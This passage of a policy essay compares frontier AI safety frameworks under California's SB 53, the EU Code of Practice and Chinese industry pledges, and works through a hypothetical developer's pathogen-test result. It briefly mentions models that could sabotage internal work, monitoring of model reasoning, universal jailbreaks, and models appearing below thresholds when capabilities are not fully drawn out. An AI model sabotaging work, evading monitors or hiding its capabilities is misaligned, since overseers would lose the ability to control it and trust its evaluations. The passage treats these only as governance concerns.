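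In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta suggest that the American and European texts are alike because many of the same people worked on both, not simply because one side copied the other. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for another part of the Code and co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Largely the same few companies commented on both texts.

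The overlap among the experts and companies involved makes the convergence between California and the EU easier to believe, but it also makes it weaker evidence that the design is good. If the two governments had studied the problem separately and reached the same design, their agreement would be some evidence of that. Caroli and Mehta also found that the more demanding state bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. They describe the measures with the widest support as a minimum common denominator, which is close to the critics' view.

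### The case for common paperwork

Critics accept that the documents look alike, but doubt that they share anything a developer would find burdensome. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this case against the voluntary policies. It argues that companies decide what their policies cover, that METR found no common threshold for a dangerous capability, and that no institution can compel a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a model. The last point is out of date for the EU, where the Commission can now fine companies under the AI Act. The first two still largely apply to SB 53 and the Code, which prescribe topics or risks but let the developer set each threshold.

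Views differ on the flexibility SB 53 gives companies. The Carnegie Endowment described the law as flexible, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gave it only 2 out of 5 on governance, objecting that developers must describe their governance but need not have basics such as oversight by the board and senior executives.

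Some of SB 53's opponents also called its requirements needless paperwork, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, but they were objecting to the burden on companies. A document can take months to write and still leave a developer's decisions unchanged. Research on organisations helps explain how this happens, even among people who mean well.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. The structure earns them trust and resources, but following it strictly may get in the way of the work, so they keep the structure and carry on the work separately. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose Orrery appoints a safety officer, publishes its thresholds and reviews them each year, while the product team fixes release dates months ahead and the officer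 sees the test results the evening before. Orrery has every part of the framework in place, but the officer can do very little with it.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies Meyer and Rowan's idea to AI. It proposes that regulatory pressure leads organisations to add visible committees, audits and reporting systems without gaining proportionate control over deployment. The hypothesis needs testing, and an organisation might instead give its new committee real power. But it gives a reason to check whether the people named in a framework can stop or delay a release.

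The law can widen the gap between paperwork and practice by rewarding companies for having an internal compliance programme, whether or not it works. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec studied American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has such a programme. She found little evidence that these programmes prevented misconduct, and argued that many may largely be window dressing. The lawyers and consultants who design them also have their own reasons to recommend elaborate ones.

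Her argument applies differently in California and the EU. A company that signs the EU Code gains a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is close to the kind of benefit she had in mind. If the AI Office accepted well-organised documents without examining their reasoning, signatories could earn that benefit with little effort. In California, SB 53 penalises a company for departing from its framework, so companies are tempted to promise less. Orrery might write a long, polished document for the EU and a vague one for California, and readers would learn little from either about how it decides to release a model.

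There is some evidence of this problem in AI companies, though not specifically in frontier safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, suggests that "symbolic compliance" may already be emerging in companies' work on responsible AI. The term refers to policies and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially changing practices or risks. The review also points to a lack of expertise, a more ordinary cause than bad faith. Companies may know how to produce the documents but not how to turn an abstract rule into something engineers can do.

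*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop where practitioners sorted regulatory requirements by effort and impact. They rated transparency and human oversight as useful and fairly easy, and technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of work for little effect. They repeatedly asked who benefited from each requirement, and valued those that helped users or developers more than those that mainly served auditors and regulators. This is a bad sign for safety frameworks, which consist largely of documentation and risk management. But practitioners can be wrong about what helps, and a threshold for a dangerous model may seem useless until a model crosses it.

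### When self-written plans work

Some research on regulation is less pessimistic about letting companies write their own rules. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard account in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can tell companies which technology to use, tell them what result to achieve, or require each company to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. They called the third approach management-based regulation and argued that it suits industries where companies differ too much for a single technical rule and where a regulator can't easily measure the result it cares about.

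Food safety rules are one example of how a plan can constrain the company that wrote it. A meat plant must write a plan that identifies where contamination could enter its process and sets limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and it must keep records. An inspector can't test every sausage, but can check whether the plant identified the obvious hazards and whether the oven reached the temperature in the plan.

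*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) extends the argument to AI, holding that fixed barriers like those beside a road are unrealistic for this technology. *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' summary of the paper, explains that AI varies too much for a prescriptive approach and that a flexible "leash" would work better. On this view, SB 53 and the Code can reasonably let developers write their own frameworks. A rule that prescribed the right biology test in 2023 might well be useless for the models of 2026.

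Frontier AI seems to meet both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions. Models and their uses vary, and a regulator can't measure success by counting catastrophes, since a reckless company may go years without one. That difficulty also makes the plans hard to judge. A food inspector can recognise a bad limit because food scientists know which temperatures kill salmonella, but biologists have no comparable standard for how much help a model can safely give a novice. An AI regulator therefore needs more expertise than a meat inspector, and enough access to question the company's reasoning.

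The defence works best for the EU, where the AI Office receives the whole Framework and the reasons for its thresholds, provided the Office has the staff the Code's chairs asked for. It is weaker for California, where SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its plan but no state body has to judge whether the plan is good. It is weakest for China's industry commitments, because a signatory need not write a plan with thresholds.

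*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, suggests that SB 53 could be a model for other states. Even though it favours a light law, the paper raises the concern that SB 53's reports could turn into routine filings and checklists. Its main test of the law is whether those reports reveal useful patterns in how models behave.

### The case for different duties

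The first two views treat the three instruments as attempts at the same thing and differ on whether the attempts succeed. The third view is that the same form serves public accountability in California, supervision in the EU, and self-discipline under state guidance in China. No single author seems to have argued this for all three places, but several have argued parts of it.

In a direct answer to Singer, Alex Colville called the similarity between the AIIA commitments and Western ones an "imagined convergence" in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). His argument depends on what Chinese companies mean when they promise to test for safety. National standards issued in 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies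 that signed AIIA's commitments had contributed to these standards. Colville concluded that the signatories probably understood "safety" in a similar way, putting the state's political security first.

He also asked three Chinese models, in English, for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work to preserve traditional cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but added government-sponsored ones and remarks about national unity. All three answers fitted the official idea of a safe model.

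Colville makes a good case that "safety testing" in a Chinese commitment need not mean what it means in Anthropic's framework. He does not show that Chinese companies neglect dangerous capabilities, since a company can censor its chatbot and also check whether it helps with cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing the results. It is hard to know how common such tests are. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

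The commitments fit the idea of a distinct Chinese duty. In the preamble to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, the companies describe their actions as industry self-regulation and call self-discipline key to earning the global community's trust. A ministry-backed body oversees this self-discipline, collects examples of good practice, and may later help turn some of them into standards. The Carnegie Endowment similarly thinks the government's own non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulation. A Chinese pledge can therefore be useful to the state before a court could enforce any of it.

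*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports a similar finding about CnAISDA, which mainly represents China in international discussions and imposes no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. The paper concludes that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems while taking different forms in each. It is therefore a source for the third view as well as the first. The two views are compatible up to a point, because an idea can spread from Seoul to Beijing and serve a new purpose there.

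California and EU frameworks also serve different purposes. A California framework is most useful when it contains exact promises that a journalist or the attorney general can compare with what the company did. An EU Framework can be very useful even if the public never sees it, because the AI Office can question the company about details that would be dangerous to publish. If Orrery left the protocol of its pathogen trial out of its public document, Californians would find it harder to hold the company to its promises, but European supervision could continue as before.

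The laws also define the harm differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Gomez and colleagues compared how SB 53 and the AI Act treat incidents and found that California's central categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU. Caroli and Mehta conclude that American and European rules are similar in how they expect a company to govern a frontier model, but differ in which models and dangers they cover. They still see an emerging consensus. Someone who holds the third view would put more weight on the differences, because they affect which risks a developer has to look for.

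In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. If the duties are the same, this would have saved companies some duplicate work with little loss to anyone. But the Code requires a signatory to publish only a summary of its Framework, and only where that is necessary. California could therefore have accepted a framework that satisfied a regulator in Brussels but that Californians could not read.

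However, different readers need not lead to different safety work. A company that operates in both California and Europe probably has one team that tests its models, and it would be wasteful to run one pathogen trial for the public and another for the AI Office. Two laws with different purposes could therefore produce the same tests and the same decision about a model. The third view can also be made to fit any evidence, because a determined supporter could explain every similarity as mere form and every difference as a separate duty. The view needs to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

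### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ on whether the texts call for the same things, whether the resulting frameworks are demanding, whether anyone enforces them, and whether they change decisions.

| Question | Convergence | Common paperwork | Different duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the texts ask for the same things? | Yes, including tests, thresholds and responses, and the remaining gaps are closing | They share topics but fix few limits | Only partly, because they differ on the risks, the reader and the meaning of a breach |
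| Are the frameworks demanding? | Increasingly, and the weakest companies are catching up | No, and companies loosen any threshold that begins to bind | Strict in what each authority cares about, and thin elsewhere |
| Does anyone enforce them? | Yes, with comparable consequences in all three places | Rarely, and mainly when a document is missing or late | Yes, but each authority punishes different failures by different means |
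| Do they change decisions? | Yes, and similar test results lead to similar decisions | Hardly ever | Yes, but the kind of decision depends on the place |

The answer may differ by jurisdiction. California and the EU could be converging while the Chinese commitments remain mostly paperwork, or a strong regulator could make the Code effective while SB 53 produces vague documents.

Shared headings can't settle whether the frameworks have converged, since people on all sides expect them. Much better evidence of convergence would be a Chinese duty to set thresholds, or a Californian duty to withhold a model that crosses one. For the same reason, the missing red lines that Singer describes are evidence against convergence.

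Any judgement of how demanding a framework is should take account of its intended readers. A thin public summary may come from a company with little to report, or from one that has given the AI Office two hundred pages. The third view, that the frameworks put different duties in one form, would be much weaker if the private version were just as thin. Convergence would look more likely if companies that had tested for only one or two dangers began testing for all the common ones, as Campos predicted.

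A lack of penalties could mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking, so it helps to know whether the authority had the information and staff to notice a breach. The grounds of a case matter too. If the attorney general sued Orrery for stopping its safety trial after sixty hours instead of the promised hundred, the framework itself would be having a practical effect. A fine for posting the document a week late would fit the critics' expectations much better.

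Decisions are the hardest to interpret, because companies delay models for many reasons, including bugs, a shortage of computing power and bad publicity. If Orrery withheld a model after a public scandal, its framework might have had nothing to do with the decision. The evidence would be stronger if Orrery had published the threshold well before the test, the model had crossed it, and the company had then accepted a costly delay that its competitors did not face.

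## Whether the three texts ask for the same things

California, the EU and the Chinese industry bodies want developers to cover much the same subjects, but they differ far more over what a developer must do when a test goes badly. The table compares SB 53, the EU Code and the industry pledges, whose latest version is CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The Shanghai framework has its own column because companies signed the pledges but not the framework. That column also covers the companion for open models by Tse and colleagues.

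| Element | SB 53 | EU Code | AIIA and CnAISDA pledges | Shanghai framework and companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control, all at mass-casualty or billion-dollar scale | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus any others the signatory finds | Abuse in "frontier fields", with no list | Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control |
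| Who sets thresholds | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The company, as "risk baselines" | The framework's authors |
| Must thresholds be measurable? | No | Yes | No | Version 1.0 named tests for its biological red line |
| Does crossing one stop release? | Only if the developer's own framework says so | Only if the risk remains unacceptable after safeguards | No | Yes, at a red line, but only as advice |
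| Internal use | Describe the approach and send the state confidential summaries | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | General risk management during development | Red zone can halt development |
| Security of weights | Describe the practices | Meet a common minimum, unless a stronger model is free to download | Protect data and infrastructure | Act at a lower capability level before publishing weights |
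| Outside evaluators | Describe the approach | Use them, with exceptions | No duty | Third-party audits for open models beyond the closed frontier |
| Updates | Review yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | Assess yearly and give updates to the AI Office within five business days | General promise to improve | Review thresholds periodically |
| Who receives the document | The public | The AI Office | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
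| What the public gets | The framework, with justified redactions | A summary, where necessary | An account of safety measures, limits and risks | Model cards and technical reports |

### Which dangers count

The EU Code and the Shanghai framework both name harmful manipulation as a risk, but SB 53 doesn't. Before releasing a model, a signatory of the Code must assess the risk that it could run a covert campaign to swing a national election, and a developer using the Shanghai framework would have a red line for such a campaign. The campaign would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk if it caused no deaths, injuries or property damage. A model that defrauded people of more than a billion dollars without human oversight might meet the definition, which covers theft, but only if the losses counted as a single incident.

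A company that sells in both California and the EU will probably test for manipulation, though it can leave the results out of its Californian report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers updated their frameworks in 2025, the year the EU published the Code, and the additions included sections on harmful manipulation. Given the timing, the Code may have widened what companies look for. But the updates also covered misaligned models and self-replication, so the companies may have been reacting to what their newer models could do.

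Developers may struggle to set a measurable limit for manipulation, the risk that SB 53 leaves out, even when a framework names it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, has draft tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but for manipulation it has a note that the developer should define a measurable tier. Setting a limit is possible, since Shanghai AI Laboratory set one for persuasion in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

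Even a shared heading can cover different risks. SB 53 and the Code both refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR's template has a section with that title, but its tier covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR left out radiological weapons because it expected even a successful attack to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because a model can't overcome the difficulty of getting the material. Those reasons are sensible, but a reader who sees the same heading in two companies' frameworks can't assume that both set limits for all four.

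### Limits that someone else could check

The Shanghai framework is the only one of these texts in which someone other than the developer sets the red lines. Zhang and colleagues quote the biological red line from version 1.0 as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework paired it with two published question sets, WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills.

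This limit is only partly shared, because the wording doesn't specify how far the barriers must fall. Almost any model that explains biology well lowers them slightly. Laboratories can compare scores on the question sets, but a model can answer correctly without enabling a novice to grow anything. The trial run by Orrery, the invented developer, assesses the danger more directly by measuring what people manage to plan with the model's help. Two developers could therefore adopt the same red line and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

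Companies' existing frameworks differ on exactly the points the laws leave open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists differences in how they define tiers and thresholds, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold. The strongest measures companies promise also differ, since some mention deleting a model's weights and others only pausing development. The Code at least requires signatories to give reasons for their choices of tiers and thresholds, testing frequency and margin.

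METR surveyed company policies and lists conditions for halting development among their common elements, though it cautions that each policy reflects a distinct approach. Of the three texts, only the Code turned that element into a rule.

### One test result in three places

Suppose Orrery sells its models in California and the EU, has signed the Code and the CnAISDA commitments, and runs a chatbot in China. In its pathogen trial, which ends on Monday 1 March 2027, volunteers with a year of university biology succeed 2.3 times as often with the new model as with a search engine. Orrery's framework sets the threshold at twice as often and has no higher biological tier. The company wants to release the model on Tuesday 1 June. The dates below are calculated from Public.Law's copy of the statute and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code.

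Orrery doesn't have to report the result to California on 1 March, because a bad test result isn't a critical safety incident and the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. If staff are already using the model, Orrery must include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within three months. But the trial concerns what customers might do with the model, so Orrery could argue that it has no bearing on internal use. The state might then first learn of the result on 1 June.

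By that day Orrery must publish a transparency report summarising the assessment, its result, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can't claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help. It may release the model once it has met the commitments in its framework. In this case, it must secure the weights, and outside biologists must try for a hundred hours to get past the safeguards without succeeding. If Orrery had committed only to having a named officer consider the result, it could release the model as soon as the officer had done so.

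In the EU, Orrery must also change its Framework, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and this model has reached the only one. If the board approves a new tier, at five times the normal success rate, on Tuesday 18 May, Orrery must give the AI Office the new version by 25 May. The change is probably material under SB 53 as well, so Orrery would have to publish the new version, with a justification, by 17 June, more than two weeks after the release.

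Orrery must give the AI Office its Model Report by 1 June. If the Office believes Orrery is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report as late as 22 June, provided Orrery supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for releasing the model but not the detailed test results. Orrery doesn't need approval, but it may release the model only if it has judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the biologists get past the filters on 28 May and Orrery can't fix the filters, it must withhold or restrict the model until it can justify judging the risk acceptable.

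The CnAISDA commitments set no deadline for Orrery and name nobody for it to report to. Orrery has promised to test before release, which it did, and to inform the public of potential risks through the model's documentation or service agreement. A sentence warning that the model may give sensitive scientific information would arguably meet the second promise. Releasing the model without safeguards would be hard to reconcile with the promise to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios", but the text doesn't specify what prevention requires. Orrery also needs the state's approval for its chatbot, and that approval depends mainly on the content of the chatbot's answers.

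Under the Shanghai framework, a result of 2.3 would require at least yellow-zone safeguards, and could well be evidence that the model had crossed the red line. Orrery might reply that it hosts the model itself and checks who its users are, but it couldn't say that if it planned to publish the weights.

If Orrery is careful, it would do almost the same thing everywhere, because its promise of a hundred hours of testing would determine what it does before any of the deadlines did. The texts differ most if Orrery wants to release the model without that testing. In California, it would need to have written a looser framework in the first place, or loosen its framework before the release. In the EU, it would have to justify its decision to a regulator that can ask for the evidence. Under the Chinese pledges, it would not have broken any specific promise.

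### If the model stays inside the company

Suppose Orrery cancels the release and keeps the model for its own research. The Code still allows it to use the model only if the risk is acceptable, but doesn't require a Model Report unless the model goes on the market. The AI Office might learn about the unreleased model from Orrery's reports on its released models. Those reports must describe how Orrery plans to develop the released models over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ in capabilities.

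California's confidential summaries are a more direct source, since Orrery must submit them even if it never releases the model. The Chinese pledges cover risk management throughout development but have no separate provision for a model that only the developer uses.

The EU Code exempts a model from its rules on securing weights if anyone can download a stronger one. A strong open release in Beijing could therefore end the duty to protect a weaker model in Paris. SB 53 has no such exemption.

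Only the Code calls for outsiders to take part in the testing, though it allows some exceptions. In California, Orrery uses outside biologists only because it promised to. The red-teaming experts in the Chinese pledges can be the company's own employees.

### For whom the pledges were written

The Chinese and English versions of the CnAISDA text seem to be written for different readers. The Chinese preamble calls self-discipline a key to gaining society's trust, while the English version refers to "the trust of the international community". Both say that signatories accept oversight by outsiders ("all sectors of society" in Chinese, "all stakeholders" in English), but neither gives those outsiders a document to inspect or a way to complain.

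The difference fits the view that the pledges serve partly to represent Chinese industry abroad, though a translation is limited evidence for this.

### Can one document serve every regime?

METR based its template mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on the common elements of company policies. It last updated the text on 13 August 2025, the month before SB 53 became law. The template is therefore a fair test of how well a document written for Europe would meet California's requirements.

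The template covers most of what California requires. It has sections on thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessors, incidents, internal responsibility and updates. It also covers internal use in some detail. For a model capable of sabotaging work inside the company, for example, it calls for automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and limits on what AI agents can change. A developer would still have to add some things, such as how it decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report.

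The thresholds for harm also differ, which a lawyer checking the headings could easily miss. METR's biological and chemical tier concerns weapons capable of killing more than 100 people, while California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If Orrery copied the template, a model that could help someone kill 70 people might fall below the tier and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

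The other difference is publication. The template commits the developer to publishing summaries where necessary, as the Code does, but SB 53 requires the developer to publish the framework itself. Orrery could write one framework, send the full text to the AI Office, and publish it in California with necessary redactions, each explained. The Code's required changelog could also supply most of the justification that SB 53 requires.

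A company might still prefer two documents, because precise promises carry more legal risk in California. Orrery could promise a hundred hours of outside testing in its European Framework and only "appropriate" testing in its Californian one. The vaguer promise wouldn't necessarily violate the ban on misleading statements. But because of that ban, Orrery couldn't safely tell Californians that its threshold was ten times the normal rate if it told the AI Office that it was twice the normal rate.

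METR has released the template into the public domain, so any company can copy it. Whether that would produce real convergence depends on which parts companies keep. A model reaches the template's biological tier by scoring about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows that the scores are misleading. The developers of those three models had already applied extra safeguards as a precaution. Before selling a model in this tier, the company would check the identity of anyone seeking advanced biological help and make sure that thousands of hours of attacks hadn't found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards.

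Outsiders could directly compare ten companies that adopted those terms, even though no law had set the threshold. If the companies kept the headings but wrote their own tiers, their frameworks would have little more than the headings in common. METR explicitly allows companies to write their own tiers. It notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers, that the safeguards may not be sufficient, and that the template may not fully comply with the Code.

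METR offered an earlier edition, based on the third draft of the Code, in simplified Chinese as well as English and French. A Chinese company could publish a version of it to fulfil its promise to disclose its safety measures. The obstacle is that the document rules out releasing the weights of any model that reaches the biological tier. Because the tier depends on scores from mid-2025, a developer of open models near today's frontier has probably reached it already. Such a company would have to change how it releases its models if it signed the document.

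### What standards could add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. The main ones are ISO 31000, which applies to organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. Bodies that work by consensus develop these standards, and industries such as aviation and medical devices have long used standards of this type.

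The frameworks were more specific about frontier AI than the general standards. They named particular dangers and capability thresholds, and often provided for incident reports and outside testing, which the standards rarely or never address. But the frameworks tended to leave out more basic matters, such as what the company meant by risk, why it chose a threshold and what a test score implied about the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards are stronger on those points. They also make top management responsible for risk and require the company to provide enough people and money, which most of the frameworks didn't clearly address.

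The most useful recommendation for comparing frameworks is to link each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. Suppose ten people a year try to make a pathogen, each with a 1% chance of success, and, very crudely, that the results of Orrery's trial apply to them. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 10%. A model that doubles each person's chance raises that to about 18%, and one that multiplies it by ten raises it to about 65%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with much confidence. But if Orrery and a rival both had to publish such a calculation, readers could see what their thresholds implied and challenge their assumptions.

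Such a standard would give developers a common unit but would not specify how much risk to accept. Orrery might accept 18% and its rival only 12%, and both could still comply. Ziosi and colleagues suggest borrowing established thresholds from other fields where they exist, but there doesn't seem to be one for help given to a would-be bioterrorist. Tse and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which the UN's scientific panel on AI calls shared, standardised risk thresholds an urgent need.

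All three places have a way to adopt such a standard. SB 53 and the AI Act both refer to outside standards, and signatories of the Code may rely on international ones where these cover the same subjects. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Chinese standards body TC260 included the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its 2025 governance framework. Its experts could therefore discuss this danger with European and American experts without first needing to agree that it exists.

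A standard that specified the right biological test today might be obsolete before its first review, because ISO reviews its standards every five years and its sister body, the IEC, has review periods of three to twelve years. It would be safer for an international standard to specify the calculation and the reasons a company must give, and to leave the choice of tests to a body that can act faster. Governments would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

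## How demanding the published frameworks are

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to METR, and none of them came from China or the EU. Nine are American, counting Google DeepMind with its parent company: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Magic. The others are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. All twelve signed the Seoul commitments, and another eight signatories had not yet published a framework.

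The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, has a newer inventory with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five had a public framework, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the French company Mistral did not. Mistral has signed the EU Code and may have given the AI Office a Framework in private, if any of its models is powerful enough to require one. But at Seoul it also promised to publish a framework by February 2025.

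The table describes the five public frameworks as the Future of Life Institute found them.

| Developer | Newest public framework in June 2026 | Harm it addresses | How it states its thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) and Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | In the first, more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage; in the second, far more extreme harm, such as threats to human existence | Mostly descriptions of capabilities, with some numbers for automated research |
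| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Descriptions, with a more numerical baseline for the top tier of AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe harm", with no detailed definition | Descriptions, with alert levels set slightly earlier |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Test scores for some cyber risks, but none disclosed for chemical and biological risks |
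| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Numbers for biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks |

Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest sign that the new laws have changed what a developer writes. Its figures for deaths and damage match those in SB 53. It uses the EU's term, "systemic risks", and covers all four risks that the EU Code makes compulsory. Two of them, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, have no threshold in Anthropic's older policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both added manipulation, but they describe their approach to it as exploratory and are not yet sure how to measure it.

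OpenAI and xAI last revised their frameworks before SB 53 became law. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would pose a catastrophic risk under the California law, but 500 deaths would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's thresholds might still catch the model, because they depend on what it can do rather than on a predicted number of deaths.

OpenAI has also signed the EU Code, which requires tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI's public framework doesn't include manipulation as a tracked category. The company may have set those tiers in the version it gives the AI Office. Outsiders can't easily check, because the Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary, and the institute's inventory contains no document labelled as one. This makes it hard to judge European supervision from published frameworks.

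### One test result under three thresholds

Orrery's pathogen trial found 2.3 times the normal success rate, which clearly crossed the company's own threshold of twice that rate. The outcome might have been different if Orrery had borrowed its threshold from another developer.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which METR quotes, the test is whether the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Someone at Orrery could argue that a 2.3-fold increase is plainly meaningful. A colleague could answer that if only 1% of the volunteers with a search engine succeeded, only 2.3%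 of those with the model did, so nearly everyone still failed.

In Microsoft's framework, the level depends more on who receives the help. A model is at the "high" level if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a scientific education. It is at the "critical" level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Orrery's volunteers have studied biology for a year, so they could belong to either group, and the level depends on how the company classifies them.

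OpenAI and Google DeepMind both compare a model with the world before today's chatbots, so a rival's dangerous release can't make their own models look harmless. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers observed that OpenAI leaves itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour. Models that cross the threshold could then face weaker safeguards, even though the threshold itself hadn't changed.

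### Whether any Chinese developer has published one

No Chinese developer seems to have published a safety framework of its own. The most recent evidence is the institute's June 2026 check of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The institute doesn't grade Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax or 01.AI, but none was on METR's list in December 2025. The companion for open models that Z.ai helped to write doesn't count, because it contains no commitments about Z.ai's own models.

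The one conflicting record is in an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which listed Z.ai as having signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, with implementation in progress. METR listed no such framework, and neither does the institute's newer inventory. The earlier edition relied on companies' survey answers for some of its other entries, so Z.ai may have reported internal rules or practices that it regarded as a framework.

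Whether Chinese companies have kept their promises is a separate dispute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader replied online that this was highly misleading. According to the reply, DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that month how they had carried out the 2024 commitments, and the so-called second round was only a plan for future work that nobody yet had reason to sign.

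The two sides are partly talking about different promises. The Seoul claim concerns Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, and it is correct, because signatories had to publish a framework and none of the three did. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, so they couldn't break that promise. Some signatories from other countries also failed to publish, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe compliance around the world as patchy. But all three Chinese signatories failed to publish, compared with five of the other seventeen.

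The July 2025 disclosures relate to the Chinese commitments and count in the companies' favour. A company that publicly answered CAICT's questions about its safety team and test datasets would have partly kept its promise to be more open, but those answers would not amount to a framework. If Orrery disclosed that it had forty safety staff and tested its models on 10,000 harmful requests, readers would learn something useful about the company, but not what test result would make it hold back a model. The institute still found no public framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai almost a year later, which suggests that the disclosures described current practices and set no thresholds.

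The reply is less convincing about the second round. In CnAISDA's *AI Security and Safety Commitments*, the network's members call the text their "code of conduct", a term that doesn't fit a work plan well. But CAICT named disclosure and testing by companies as its next steps, and the members who launched the text are mainly research institutions, so DeepSeek's absence from the launch is weak evidence that it had refused anything. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek as having signed the July 2025 text, but its explanation refers to the 2024 commitments, so the listing doesn't settle whether DeepSeek signed. Whether it signed matters little here, since neither text requires a company to write a framework.

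### Counting the parts and grading them

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. This last gap matters a great deal, because a model can appear to be below a threshold if testers give up too early.

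METR checks only whether an element is present, while SaferAI also scores its strength. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

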